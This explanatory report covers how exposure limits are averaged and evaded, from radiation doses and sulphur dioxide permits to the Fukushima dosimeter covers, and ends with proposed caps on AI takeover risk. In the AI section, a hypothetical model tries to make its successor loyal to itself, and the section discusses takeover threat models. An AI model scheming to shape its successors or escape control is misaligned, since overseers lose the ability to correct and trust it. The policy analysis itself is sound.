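If the average rate stays the same, a longer averaging period loosens a limit and a shorter one tightens it. Japan's labour ministry shortened the period for women who might become pregnant, to protect a fetus before the woman knew of the pregnancy. It divided the limit of 100 mSv in five years by twenty, which gave 5 mSv in each defined three-month period. Both limits average 20 mSv a year, but a man may receive up to 50 mSv in a single year, while a woman under the quarterly limit may receive no more than 20 mSv.

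A limit averaged over a longer period must therefore be set at a lower rate to stay equally strict. How much lower depends on how much the quantity varies. If a plant emitted the same amount every hour, its hourly and 30-day averages would be identical, and the limit would not need to change. But suppose it emits 300 pounds an hour for 95% of the time and 900 pounds an hour for the other 5%. An hourly limit would have to be at least 900 pounds for the plant to comply, but its 30-day average is only about 330 pounds an hour. A 30-day average limit of 900 pounds an hour would let it nearly triple its emissions.

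Coal plants emit sulphur dioxide, a gas that can make breathing difficult. The EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Dioxide* (2010) replaced the older daily and annual air quality standards with an hourly standard of 75 parts per billion. To check compliance, regulators take the highest hourly concentration from each day, find the 99th percentile of those values for each year, and average the results over three years.

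States with areas that exceed the standard must limit emissions from nearby plants. The EPA used to recommend hourly emission limits, to match the standard. EPA's *Guidance for 1-Hour SO2 Nonattainment Area SIP Submissions* (2014) accepts longer averages as well, as long as they are about as strict. The maximum is 30 days, as the EPA noted when it reviewed a plan for central New Hampshire. The formula is

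30-day limit = hourly limit × (99th percentile of 30-day averages ÷ 99th percentile of hourly emissions)

The EPA illustrated it with Canadys Station, a coal plant in South Carolina that has since closed:

1. A computer model of the air around the plant gives the constant emission rate at which the air would just meet the standard. The EPA calls this the critical emission value. For Canadys it was 1,831 pounds an hour, which would be the hourly limit.
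2. The regulator collects hourly emission data that show how much emissions will vary once the plan is in force. The example assumed that Canadys would install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. The plant had never had one, so the EPA used data from a Wisconsin unit that did.
3. From these data, the regulator calculates a new 30-day average at the end of each day on which the unit operated.
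4. The 99th percentile was 493 pounds an hour for the hourly values and 338 for the 30-day averages.
5. Dividing 338 by 493 gives about 0.685.
6. Multiplying 1,831 by 0.685 gives a 30-day limit of 1,254 pounds an hour.

The Wisconsin unit's emissions were much lower than 1,831 pounds, but this does not affect the result because the method uses only the ratio. The EPA used the 99th percentiles because a plant is most likely to break its limit when emissions are high, and because one freak reading affects a percentile less than it affects the maximum.

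The recommended average leaves out hours when the plant is not running, so an owner cannot offset high emissions by shutting down for a week.

The EPA analysed emissions from 615 coal-burning sources between 2009 and 2013 to find typical ratios. The last column applies the average ratios to the Canadys limit of 1,831 pounds an hour.

| Pollution control | Sources | 24-hour ratio | 30-day ratio | Standard deviation of 30-day ratio | 30-day limit (pounds an hour) |
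|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet scrubber | 210 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 1,300 |
| Dry scrubber | 90 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 1,154 |
| No advanced controls | 315 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 1,446 |

On average, a 30-day limit must be 21 to 37% lower than an hourly one, and a 24-hour limit 7 to 19% lower. Sources with scrubbers need the larger reductions because much of the variation in their emissions comes from how the scrubbers operate, and emissions can jump when a scrubber is not working.

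The average ratios are a poor substitute for data from a comparable plant. Among sources with wet scrubbers, the ratio's standard deviation is so large that 0.5 would not be unusual. A source with that ratio would need a 30-day limit of about 916 pounds an hour, but the average ratio would set the limit at 1,300.

### Short peaks

A 30-day average does not limit emissions in any particular hour. Suppose the plant runs continuously for 30 days, or 720 hours, under the limit of 1,254 pounds an hour. If it emits 1,100 pounds an hour for 680 hours, it can emit about 3,870 pounds an hour in the other 40. That is more than twice the critical emission value of 1,831 pounds an hour, although the plant's total emissions are 32% lower than if it had emitted at that rate for all 30 days.

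The main danger from sulphur dioxide is a short exposure rather than a long-term total. The hourly standard is based on studies in which people with asthma developed breathing problems after 5 to 10 minutes of exposure while breathing hard, according to EPA's *Review of the Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Sulfur Oxides* (2019). A long average therefore protects people only if it also keeps the peaks rare or small.

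The EPA accepted that plants complying with a 30-day limit might sometimes exceed the critical emission value. But it argued that high emissions violate the air quality standard only when the weather also traps the gas or carries it to the same place, and such weather is uncommon. If emission peaks are also rare, they will seldom coincide with that weather. The lower average also reduces emissions outside the peaks, including in hours with bad weather.

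The EPA tested this argument by combining five years of South Carolina weather with emissions that just met the 1,254-pound limit. With the Wisconsin unit's emissions in their original order, the result was 46 ppb, against a standard of 75 ppb. The EPA then shuffled the hourly emissions at random 100 times and got results between 50 and 58 ppb, even though emissions exceeded 1,831 pounds in just under 1% of hours. Data from a unit without a scrubber gave similar results. When the EPA repeated the emission pattern of each single year in turn, the highest result was 59 ppb.

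The EPA modeled concentrations as proportional to emissions, so a plant emitting a constant 1,254 pounds an hour would produce about 51 ppb. The peaks in the shuffled runs raised the result by at most about 7 ppb above that, less than the 24 ppb margin the lower limit had created.

The test is good evidence that occasional, scattered peaks will not break the standard, but weaker evidence about peaks that last for days or tend to come with particular weather. Random shuffling breaks up a long scrubber failure into separate hours. The unshuffled run kept such failures intact, but it matched emissions from Wisconsin with weather from South Carolina, so it could not show whether a plant emits most when the local weather leads to the highest concentrations. Such a link is plausible because electricity demand depends on the weather. The EPA noticed that the unshuffled run gave lower concentrations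 than the shuffled ones, but did not investigate why.

People can also breathe harmful peaks even when the standard is met. Because the standard uses the 99th percentile, the three worst days of a year do not count toward the result, however high the concentrations. The low average does not protect a person with asthma who is exercising near the plant on one of those days.

The EPA acknowledged that its argument would be weaker for a plant that often offset high emissions with low ones. It thought adding limits on the frequency or size of peaks was especially important for such plants. A 30-day average with a limit on peaks has much the same structure as the ICRP's five-year total with an annual maximum.

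The courts have not settled whether the longer averages are adequate. Earthjustice's *Court Decision Leaves EPA Air Safeguard in Place* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 75 ppb standard against an industry challenge in 2012. But that case was about the standard itself, and the EPA had not yet issued its guidance on averaging.

In December 2020 the Sierra Club and two other environmental groups challenged the EPA's approval of a sulphur dioxide plan for an area around Indiana, Pennsylvania. Before the court ruled, the EPA asked the court to let it reconsider the plan (EPA, 2022). The court agreed in August 2021 and left the approval in force in the meantime. A year later, the EPA proposed to reject part of the plan. It was still citing the 2014 guidance in September 2024, in another rule on the same area (EPA, 2024).

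## Are the limits kept, and how have people got round them?

Recorded radiation doses are usually far below the limits. In the United States, workers with a measurable dose received an average of 1.6 mSv in 2024, about 3% of the annual limit. But employers can meet every individual limit by sharing a job among more people. At Fukushima, a subcontractor had workers cover their dosimeters with lead. It is often impossible to tell whether a plant complies with its emission limits, because its permit requires too little measurement.

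### Recorded doses

*Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) compiles the doses that 166 NRC-licensed organizations reported for 2024. These organizations monitored 90,579 people, of whom 42,352 received a measurable dose. These doses added up to 68.2 person-sieverts.

Given that total, at most 3,400 people could have received 20 mSv or more, and at most 1,360 could have received 50 mSv or more. The real numbers must be much lower, because 3,400 people at 20 mSv would account for the entire total, and another 39,000 people also received a dose.

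The figures cover reactors, industrial radiography and three other kinds of licensee, but not hospitals. This is a large omission. *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2022), a survey by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, estimates that medicine employs about four-fifths of the people worldwide who work with human-made radiation. For 2010 to 2014, it put the average dose from human-made sources at 0.5 mSv a year, for about 11.4 million workers. Another 12.6 million people, mostly miners, received about 2 mSv a year from natural sources at work. Uranium miners averaged 2.8 mSv.

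These are rough estimates. The number of workers exposed to human-made sources could be from 6 to 21 million, and employers do not individually monitor most of those exposed to natural sources. The survey also leaves out accidents such as Fukushima, which caused some of the highest doses. UNSCEAR reports that fewer workers now receive high doses, but some people could still exceed 50 mSv even if the average is as low as 0.5 mSv.

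Much less is known about whether doses stay within the newer limit for the lens of the eye, which is an average of 20 mSv a year and a maximum of 50 mSv in any single year. Only 3 of the 24 countries that sent UNSCEAR data on diagnostic radiology included doses to the lens, and the averages they reported were below 7 mSv a year. But UNSCEAR also found published doses of up to 60 mGy a year in industrial radiography, which is above the single-year maximum.

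### Why average doses fell

An average dose can fall because people receive less radiation, or because employers monitor more people who receive very little. Both happened between 1975–1979 and 2010–2014, according to UNSCEAR's estimates.

| Sector | Monitored workers | Total dose per year (person-sieverts) | Average dose per year (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power and its fuel | 560,000 → 762,000 | 2,300 → 483 | 4.4 → 0.6 |
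| Medicine | 1.3 million → 9 million | 1,000 → 4,500 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Industry | 530,000 → 1.1 million | 870 → 440 | 1.6 → 0.4 |
| Education | 140,000 → 540,000 | 74 → 38 | 0.55 → 0.07 |

In the nuclear industry, the average dose per worker fell mostly because the total dose fell, rather than because more workers shared it. If the total had stayed at 2,300 person-sieverts, the larger workforce would have averaged about 3 mSv, not 0.6. The industry also generated much more electricity at the end of the period than at the start. In other industries, the total dose halved while the number of workers doubled, so the two changes contributed about equally to the fall in the average. In medicine, the total dose rose, although part of the increase reflects better information about the number of workers.

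An average dose can fall because employers monitor more people, even if exposure has not fallen. In education, the average fell by about a third between 1990–1994 and 2010–2014, from 0.11 to 0.07 mSv, only because employers monitored 230,000 more people, nearly all of whom had no measurable dose. Over the same period, the total dose rose from 33 to 38 person-sieverts, and the average among people with measurable doses rose from 1.1 to 1.2 mSv. Countries also differ in whom they monitor and how they record very small doses, so a lower national average does not necessarily mean better protection.

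The ICRP's 1990 limits cannot explain the early part of the real fall. The average dose in the nuclear industry had already dropped to 2.6 mSv by the late 1980s. The total dose then fell from 2,500 to 1,400 person-sieverts by the early 1990s, but the European Union did not put the new limits into law until 1996. The United States never adopted them for workers, and its average dose is now so far below its own limit of 50 mSv that this limit can directly restrict only a few people.

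The duty to keep doses low (ALARA) is a more likely explanation, because it applies to a dose of 2 mSv as well as one of 49 mSv. But its effect is hard to separate from that of improvements in technology and working methods over the same decades. Technology matters a lot. According to Brock and colleagues, workers at the average American boiling-water reactor received 950 person-mSv in total in 2024, three times as much as at the average pressurized-water reactor, although both types were subject to the same limits and the same duty.

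The limits may also have lowered doses indirectly, by encouraging designers to add shielding that kept everyone's dose well below the limits. The record does not show that limits alone would have produced today's doses, because nuclear plants have had both limits and ALARA for decades. If the NRC goes ahead with its plan to drop ALARA and keep the main limits, later American data will test this better.

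### Sharing the dose among more workers

Suppose a repair takes 10 hours of work in a place where the dose rate is 10 mSv an hour. Each person also spends 15 minutes there getting into position and leaving. If n people share the work equally, then

dose per worker = 10 × (10/n + 0.25) mSv

total dose = 10 × (10 + 0.25n) mSv

| Workers | Dose per worker (mSv) | Total dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
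| 3 | 35.8 | 107.5 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 115 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 150 |

The employer can meet the 50 mSv limit by using three workers. Using twenty makes each worker's dose much lower, but the total dose and, under the linear model, the expected number of cancers are both 46% higher than if one person had done the job.

Individual limits give employers no reason to use six workers instead of twenty, or to reduce the dose rate first. The ALARA principle gives them one if they apply it to the total dose. The NRC plans to use a value of $5,200 per person-rem to judge protective measures, which would put the cost of the extra 47.5 mSv at about $25,000.

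Employers have long relied on short-term workers for jobs in nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors 1979*, about 3,200 of the people who finished a job at an American reactor that year were transient workers, with an average dose of about 10 mSv. In the 1980 edition, the figure was about 3,900, with the same average dose. The total dose to transient workers therefore rose by about a fifth, from roughly 32 to 39 person-sieverts, while the average stayed well within the limits.

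Moving between employers is still common. About a quarter of the people in the American data for 2024 (22,509) were monitored by two or more licensees. On average, these people had records with about three licensees. Brock and colleagues combined each person's records and found an average measurable dose of 1.6 mSv. Treating every record as a different person would have given 1.15 mSv.

None of this proves that employers hired people to spread dose. Reactors need many specialists for a few weeks during refuelling and repairs, and those specialists then move on to the next plant. Annual doses don't show how many people did each job, how long it took or whether a smaller crew could have done it with better shielding, and a regulator would need to know all of this to identify dose spreading.

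Workers who change employers can also exceed a limit without anyone noticing. Someone who receives 30 mSv at each of two plants in a year has exceeded 50 mSv, but neither employer's records show it. The NRC's database can catch this because it combines the records. According to UNSCEAR, most UN member states have no national dose register or other central collection of records.

### Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Japan's limit for emergency workers was 100 mSv until 14 March, when the government raised it to 250 mSv so that experienced staff could keep working on the damaged reactors.

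Six employees of the plant's owner, TEPCO, exceeded even the higher limit. The highest dose was about 679 mSv, of which 590 mSv came from radioactive material inside the body. A dosimeter worn on the chest does not measure internal doses, and TEPCO took more than two months to discover the first dose above the limit. The tsunami had also ruined most of the plant's dosimeters, so some teams shared a single dosimeter during the first weeks.

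Of roughly 20,000 emergency workers, 174 exceeded 100 mSv. Six of them were counted only in 2013, when the labour ministry had the internal doses of 479 workers corrected. An official record can therefore understate doses without fraud.

The government restored the 100 mSv emergency limit for new workers in November 2011 and for most others in December. Most work at the site then came under the ordinary limits of 50 mSv in a year and 100 mSv in five years. These limits gave both subcontractors and their workers a reason to hide doses, because a worker who reached a limit lost the job and the subcontractor lost someone it needed to complete its contract.

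In December 2011 an executive of Build-Up, a subcontractor, told workers to put lead covers over their dosimeters. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun exposed this in July 2012, using a recording made by workers. The executive admitted it and said that nine workers had used the covers for a few hours on one day. Three millimetres of lead stop only about 30% of the gamma rays from caesium-137, one of the main contaminants at the site, but that would reduce a recorded dose from 50 mSv to about 35 mSv, so the worker could have gone on working.

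TEPCO later introduced protective suits with a transparent panel on the chest, so that supervisors could see the dosimeter. This makes a cover harder to hide, but does not help if the supervisor ordered it. A regulator could also compare the readings of people who did the same job, but this would not reveal the covers if the whole team used them.

The case became known because someone made a recording. A covered dosimeter gives a low reading that looks like the result of careful work, so nobody can tell from dose statistics how often this happens. One proven case, even if it is the only one, is not enough to judge whether the practice is common or rare.

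The Fukushima accident happened in the last three weeks of one of Japan's five-year blocks. Officials nevertheless kept workers who had exceeded 100 mSv out of ordinary radiation work until the next block ended, on 31 March 2016. On 1 April their five-year dose count reset to zero, and they could legally return to that work.

A reset alone would have let the most exposed workers add up to 100 mSv to their emergency dose every five years. The labour ministry therefore told employers to set personal limits that would keep each of these workers below 1,000 mSv over a lifetime. In outline, the calculation is

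personal five-year limit = 5 × (1,000 − lifetime dose so far) ÷ years of work left

With 30 years of work left, the worker with 679 mSv would have a five-year limit of about 54 mSv. For a colleague with 150 mSv and as many years left, the formula gives about 142 mSv, so the ordinary limit of 100 mSv applies instead. The formula lowers the limit only for people who have already received more than 400 mSv if they have 30 years left, or more than 100 mSv if they have 45.

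The method avoids the worst problem with Germany's cap, which is that some uranium miners had already passed it when it began to apply to them. A Japanese worker who stays within the personal limits keeps some allowance for every remaining year of work and can plan around it. But the calculation depends on the recorded lifetime dose, so the later limits will be too high if a worker hid some of that dose or an employer underestimated it.

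### Emission limits that inspectors could not check

In 2019 the United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources, plants that avoid stricter rules by accepting limits in their permits. There were more than twice as many of them as major sources. *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined whether such limits were clear enough to enforce.

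The auditors chose natural gas extraction, an industry with many synthetic minor sources, and two states with especially many of them, Colorado and Oklahoma. In each state they picked eight facilities at random from those that could emit at least 80% of the major source threshold. The 16 facilities had 30 permits containing 523 limits. The auditors compared each limit with EPA guidance and found that 23 of the 30 permits fell short in some way.

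| Problem | Number of limits |
|---|---|
| Too little information to check the calculation behind the limit | 96 |
| Too little monitoring to confirm that pollution controls worked as assumed | 55 |
| No stated method for determining compliance | 26 |
| A time period that did not follow the guidance | 25 |

The first figure is from the body of the audit; its summary page gives 102 of 529 limits. Some limits may have had more than one of these problems, so the number with at least one is between 96 and 202 of the 523, or 18 to 39%.

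The problems with time periods involved the rolling totals that the EPA has wanted since the 1980s. One Colorado permit had nine annual limits without a rolling total, which the state attributed to a permit writer's mistake. Oklahoma used a template that said only "tons per year", so fourteen limits did not make clear that the total had to roll forward each month.

Missing calculations were more common. One permit cited only "conservative" emission factors from the Texas environmental agency and gave no reference for finding them. In another 20 cases, the permit assumed that a device removed at least 95% of the pollution, but neither the permit nor its supporting documents contained a test result or a manufacturer's guarantee.

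The assumed efficiency can decide whether a plant counts as major. One facility would emit 1,127 tons of volatile organic compounds a year without controls. Its permit assumed that a combustion device would burn 95% of them, leaving 56 tons, below the 100-ton threshold. If the device burned only 91%, the facility would emit just over 100 tons, and at 60% it would emit about 450. A 2014 EPA study tested eight sites and found a device working at 60% at one of them.

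Most of the permits that relied on these devices required operators to check that the pilot light was on and to look for smoke. These checks can reveal a device that has failed completely, but not a drop in efficiency from 95% to 91%. Another facility in the audit had permitted emissions of 95.05 tons. If one of its four devices dropped to 60% efficiency for about six days, the facility's emissions would exceed 100 tons, perhaps without anyone knowing. Better monitoring is difficult at remote sites that have no staff and little electricity.

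The states had inspected all 16 facilities, generally as the EPA asked. The weakness was in the permits, under which an inspector could complete every required check and still not know how much the plant emitted.

The auditors did not measure emissions, so the audit does not show that any of the 16 facilities exceeded its limits. Colorado officials said that operators' own tests showed 95% efficiency most of the time. The sample is also weak evidence of the national rate of bad permits, because the auditors chose an industry and two states where they had reason to expect problems.

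The audit describes a 2018 study by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, of 21 American plants that turn wood into fuel pellets. Measurements showed that seven had emitted more than their permits allowed. Most plants in the industry had blanket limits, such as 249 tons a year, of the kind that Arraj had refused to count in 1987. The excess emissions don't prove that the permits were shams, because the industry was new and regulators had used emission factors that nobody had properly tested. After further tests, Louisiana required two plants to get major source permits.

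### What the EPA has done since the audit

The EPA accepted all five of the audit's recommendations in 2021 and promised to complete them by the end of 2024. It then postponed several of the deadlines. In December 2025 its air office declared all five complete, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The inspector general agreed about only one, a review of the evidence on combustion devices. The position at the end of March 2026 was:

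| Recommendation | Accepted as complete? |
|---|---|
| Update the guidance on supporting and documenting limits | No |
| Review samples of permits regularly | No |
| Review the evidence on combustion devices | Yes |
| Put the EPA's main expectations for these permits into official guidance | No |
| Ensure that states let the public comment | No |

The inspector general planned to discuss alternative measures for the other four. Oklahoma, which had not invited comments on individual synthetic minor permits, changed its rules in September 2021. But in July 2026 the EPA proposed letting states decide whether to invite comments.

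Regulators do not always know which plants to inspect. A later audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies* (2024), found that two large agencies had failed to keep track of plants that might pollute heavily. E&E News' *EPA, watchdog clash over state air permitting oversight* places the agencies in Texas and California. In March 2026 the EPA had still not confirmed that the Los Angeles region's air agency had a complete list of the synthetic minor plants closest to the major source threshold. A plant missing from such a list may go uninspected, and any violations there would then be missing from counts based on inspections.

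## What limits on AI risk per month, per year or in total have been proposed?

The most specific proposal comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which suggested that the US government could limit each leading AI company to, for example, a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at this cap for 18 months would run a total risk of about 16.5%, and three such companies together would run about 42%. Other researchers have proposed yearly limits, mostly to illustrate what form a limit could take. A 2025 review of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks found that none stated what probability of catastrophe the company would accept.

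### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in that time is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

With a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3%. This is slightly less than 12% because each later month adds risk only if the earlier ones pass without a catastrophe.

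Hazards from different periods add up, as radiation doses do, but probabilities do not. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Two such periods have a total hazard of 2.77, which is a 94% chance of catastrophe, whereas adding the probabilities would give 150%. A hazard rate can also be greater than 1. At a constant 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month is about 70%. At low levels the two measures are almost the same, so a 1% chance per month corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.01005 a month.

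### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wrote its proposal a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. It set out four options. Three of them restrict what companies do:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
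- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, to help with AI research

The fourth option limits the risk itself. The group thought this would be the best system if a government could run it well, though the hardest to prepare. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a specific future period, and a weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below the limit. The assessors must estimate future risk because a regulator cannot learn from past failures if a single failure would be irreversible.

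The group's main reason for limiting risk is that the speed of progress is an imperfect proxy for danger. Under a risk limit, a company could benefit from switching to a safer method, even one ten times less efficient, because its assessed risk would fall. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a risk limit would give the company a reason to withdraw that model, while a general slowdown would not.

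The 1% figure comes from a worked example, not from a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate. The AI Futures Project assumed that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. It put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75%, and assumed that regulation could lower this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. With three leading companies, this averaged roughly 1% per company per month.

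A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95% a month for each of three companies over 18 months, so the numbers fit if development still takes 18 months. If it took a year longer, each company's average would have to fall to about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%.

The next table shows the total risk if every company is at the 1% cap every month. It combines the companies' risks because a takeover by any one company's AI would affect everyone.

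| Time at the cap | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 30 months | 26.0% | 59.5% |
| 60 months | 45.3% | 83.6% |

For 18 months, the calculation is 1 − 0.99¹⁸ for one company and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ for three. These figures are ceilings, so a company whose risk was far below 1% in most months would have a much lower total. The true risk could still exceed the ceiling if the assessors underestimated it.

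A monthly cap on each company does not limit the number of months or companies. If a fourth company entered and also ran a 1% risk each month, the total risk over 18 months would rise from 42% to about 52%. Similarly, employers can raise the total radiation dose from a repair by adding workers who each stay within their own limit.

The cap a government enforced might also be looser than 1%. The group expected the early months to be less risky than later ones, so it wanted the monthly maximum to be higher than the 1% average, but did not say how much higher. If the maximum were 2% and the average were not limited, three companies could run a total risk of 66% in 18 months. The ICRP dealt with this problem by limiting a worker's five-year total as well as the dose in any one year.

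The AI Futures Project itself called a 1% risk a month "enormously high". It noted that American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk averages nearly 14,000 times that rate per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. But the group thought that even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI was improving so fast. It would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The ICRP, by contrast, based its limit on the level of harm to a worker that people would find unacceptable.

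The group also described weaknesses of its proposal. Companies would pressure assessors to give low estimates. A hostile government could punish a company through biased assessments, and the company could not prove the bias, whereas a limit on computing power is easier to check. A limit on near-term risk also does little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results.

Assessors would also need to agree on what counts as a takeover. They could count it from the moment a company can no longer switch off its own data centre, a vague criterion but one that would be met early. A billion deaths would be much clearer evidence, but by then governments might have lost the power to respond.

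### Can a government promise both low risk and a short delay?

A strict monthly ceiling on risk could delay AI development for years if safety research progresses slowly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined when a government could guarantee both a ceiling on risk and a maximum delay. Gan modelled a lab whose computing power doubles every six months. The lab divides this power among customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%.

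The lab's hazard rate is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly risk from operating the current model, k is the risk from each unit of progress to a stronger model, v is the speed of progress, and S is the lab's safety knowledge. Gan calls the first kind of risk state hazard and the second kind step hazard. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves both.

If a lab takes twice as long to make the same progress, it faces the same total step hazard but is exposed to state hazard for twice as long. Slowing down therefore helps only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would stretch development from 18 to 30 months. If safety research turned out to be useless, the delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A pause stops step hazard, but the existing model's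 state hazard continues.

At full speed, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, and three-quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months. Gan set a joint ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% a month each. At full speed, the companies would exceed the joint ceiling from the fourteenth month.

The government also promises that no stage of development will be delayed by more than 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan worked out the minimum safety research that both promises require:

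1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
4. The government allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

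These steps set only a minimum, because a lab that spends everything on safety never develops the final model. Gan therefore looked for a workable policy, in which the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and put the other 87.5% into safety.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first 30 months, when the lab serves nobody.

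If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the same policy leaves a risk of only 2%. A government that was sure of this could choose a policy that reduces services less, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five-year services, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

### How much of Gan's result is judgement?

The main inputs are judgements from the AI Futures Project's example: 18 months of development, a 75% risk at full speed, a 40% risk under regulation, three companies and a year's lead over the rival. Gan says the results show what these judgements imply and are not estimates.

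Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause and used the fall in risk from 75% to 40% to infer how productive safety research would be. The 8% therefore depends on the group's guess about how much regulation would help, so it cannot independently support that guess. Gan also had to assume that state and step hazard are equally large at full speed, that most of the danger comes late, and that extra computing power for safety brings diminishing returns.

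Gan cites other, much lower estimates of the danger. A group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the starting risk is lower and the ceiling falls in proportion, safety research must still be just as productive. The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rules, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the lab has developed the final model.

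### Monthly risk and total risk can diverge

A monthly ceiling does not guarantee a low total risk. If the three companies stayed at Gan's joint ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be about 1.48 and the chance of catastrophe 77%, slightly higher than the 75% at full speed with no ceiling. The policy that ends with an 8% risk does much better because the lab learns enough about safety in advance to keep its hazard rate far below the ceiling most of the time.

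A policy can also greatly reduce total risk and still exceed the monthly ceiling. Gan considered a lab that pauses capability research for the first 12 months, moves that budget into safety, and then resumes with the usual safety share. The total risk falls from 75% to 15%, but the hazard rate still exceeds the ceiling near the end. Staying below it would take a pause of 17.2 months, which is longer than the deadline allows. A government that enforced only the monthly ceiling would therefore have to reject the 12-month pause.

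A ceiling on one country's companies may increase global risk if a rival country keeps racing. Gan (2026) models this scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* and finds that the ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises global risk. This is because the ceiling delays the leader mostly in the last stages, when the rival can catch up with highly capable and dangerous models of its own.

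### Yearly limits and risk budgets

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers set a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time. It compares this tolerance to a budget that developers "spend" as they build models. For example, a developer that wants to improve its models' coding might spend more of its budget on the risk of cyberattacks. The paper recommends that regulators ideally choose the total through a democratic process, as they do in aviation.

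Since yearly risk can't be measured directly, the developer would convert the tolerance into pairs of tests, one of what a model can do and one of how good the safeguards are. In a fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If it cannot, it must stop development until it can.

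Another of their examples allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, a risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6%, and a risk of 10% a year comes to 65%. These harms are much smaller than human extinction or a permanent AI takeover, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's 1% a month.

Developers divide this kind of budget among types of risk. The tolerance is a yearly rate, so the risk they run this year does not reduce what they may run next year, as it would under a lifetime dose cap. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for monitoring AI risk, divides its budget among a system's datasets, hardware and models, and requires the system to stay within the budget at every moment.

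In the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. A company at the 1% monthly cap would run an annual risk of 11.4%, about 11 million times as high.

### Limits on each decision

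In an earlier proposal, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) focused on decisions, arguing that much of the danger comes from a few large ones, such as whether to start training a model or release it. A threshold might prohibit any decision that raises the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Regulators would choose X and Y, or companies would until regulators did.

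Koessler and colleagues thought explicit risk thresholds would make it harder for a company to decide after the fact that whatever risk it had found was acceptable. But thresholds would also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and the estimates were already unreliable. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, and to base day-to-day decisions mostly on those.

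A limit on the risk from each decision does not limit the total risk, because a company can make any number of decisions. If each new model is allowed to add one percentage point of risk, ten models could add ten points.

Many companies assess marginal risk, the increase in risk over a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that overall risk can rise undetected if the baseline keeps moving. Each release in effect resets the count to zero, as the start of a new fixed period does for radiation doses, except that the earlier models may still be in use.

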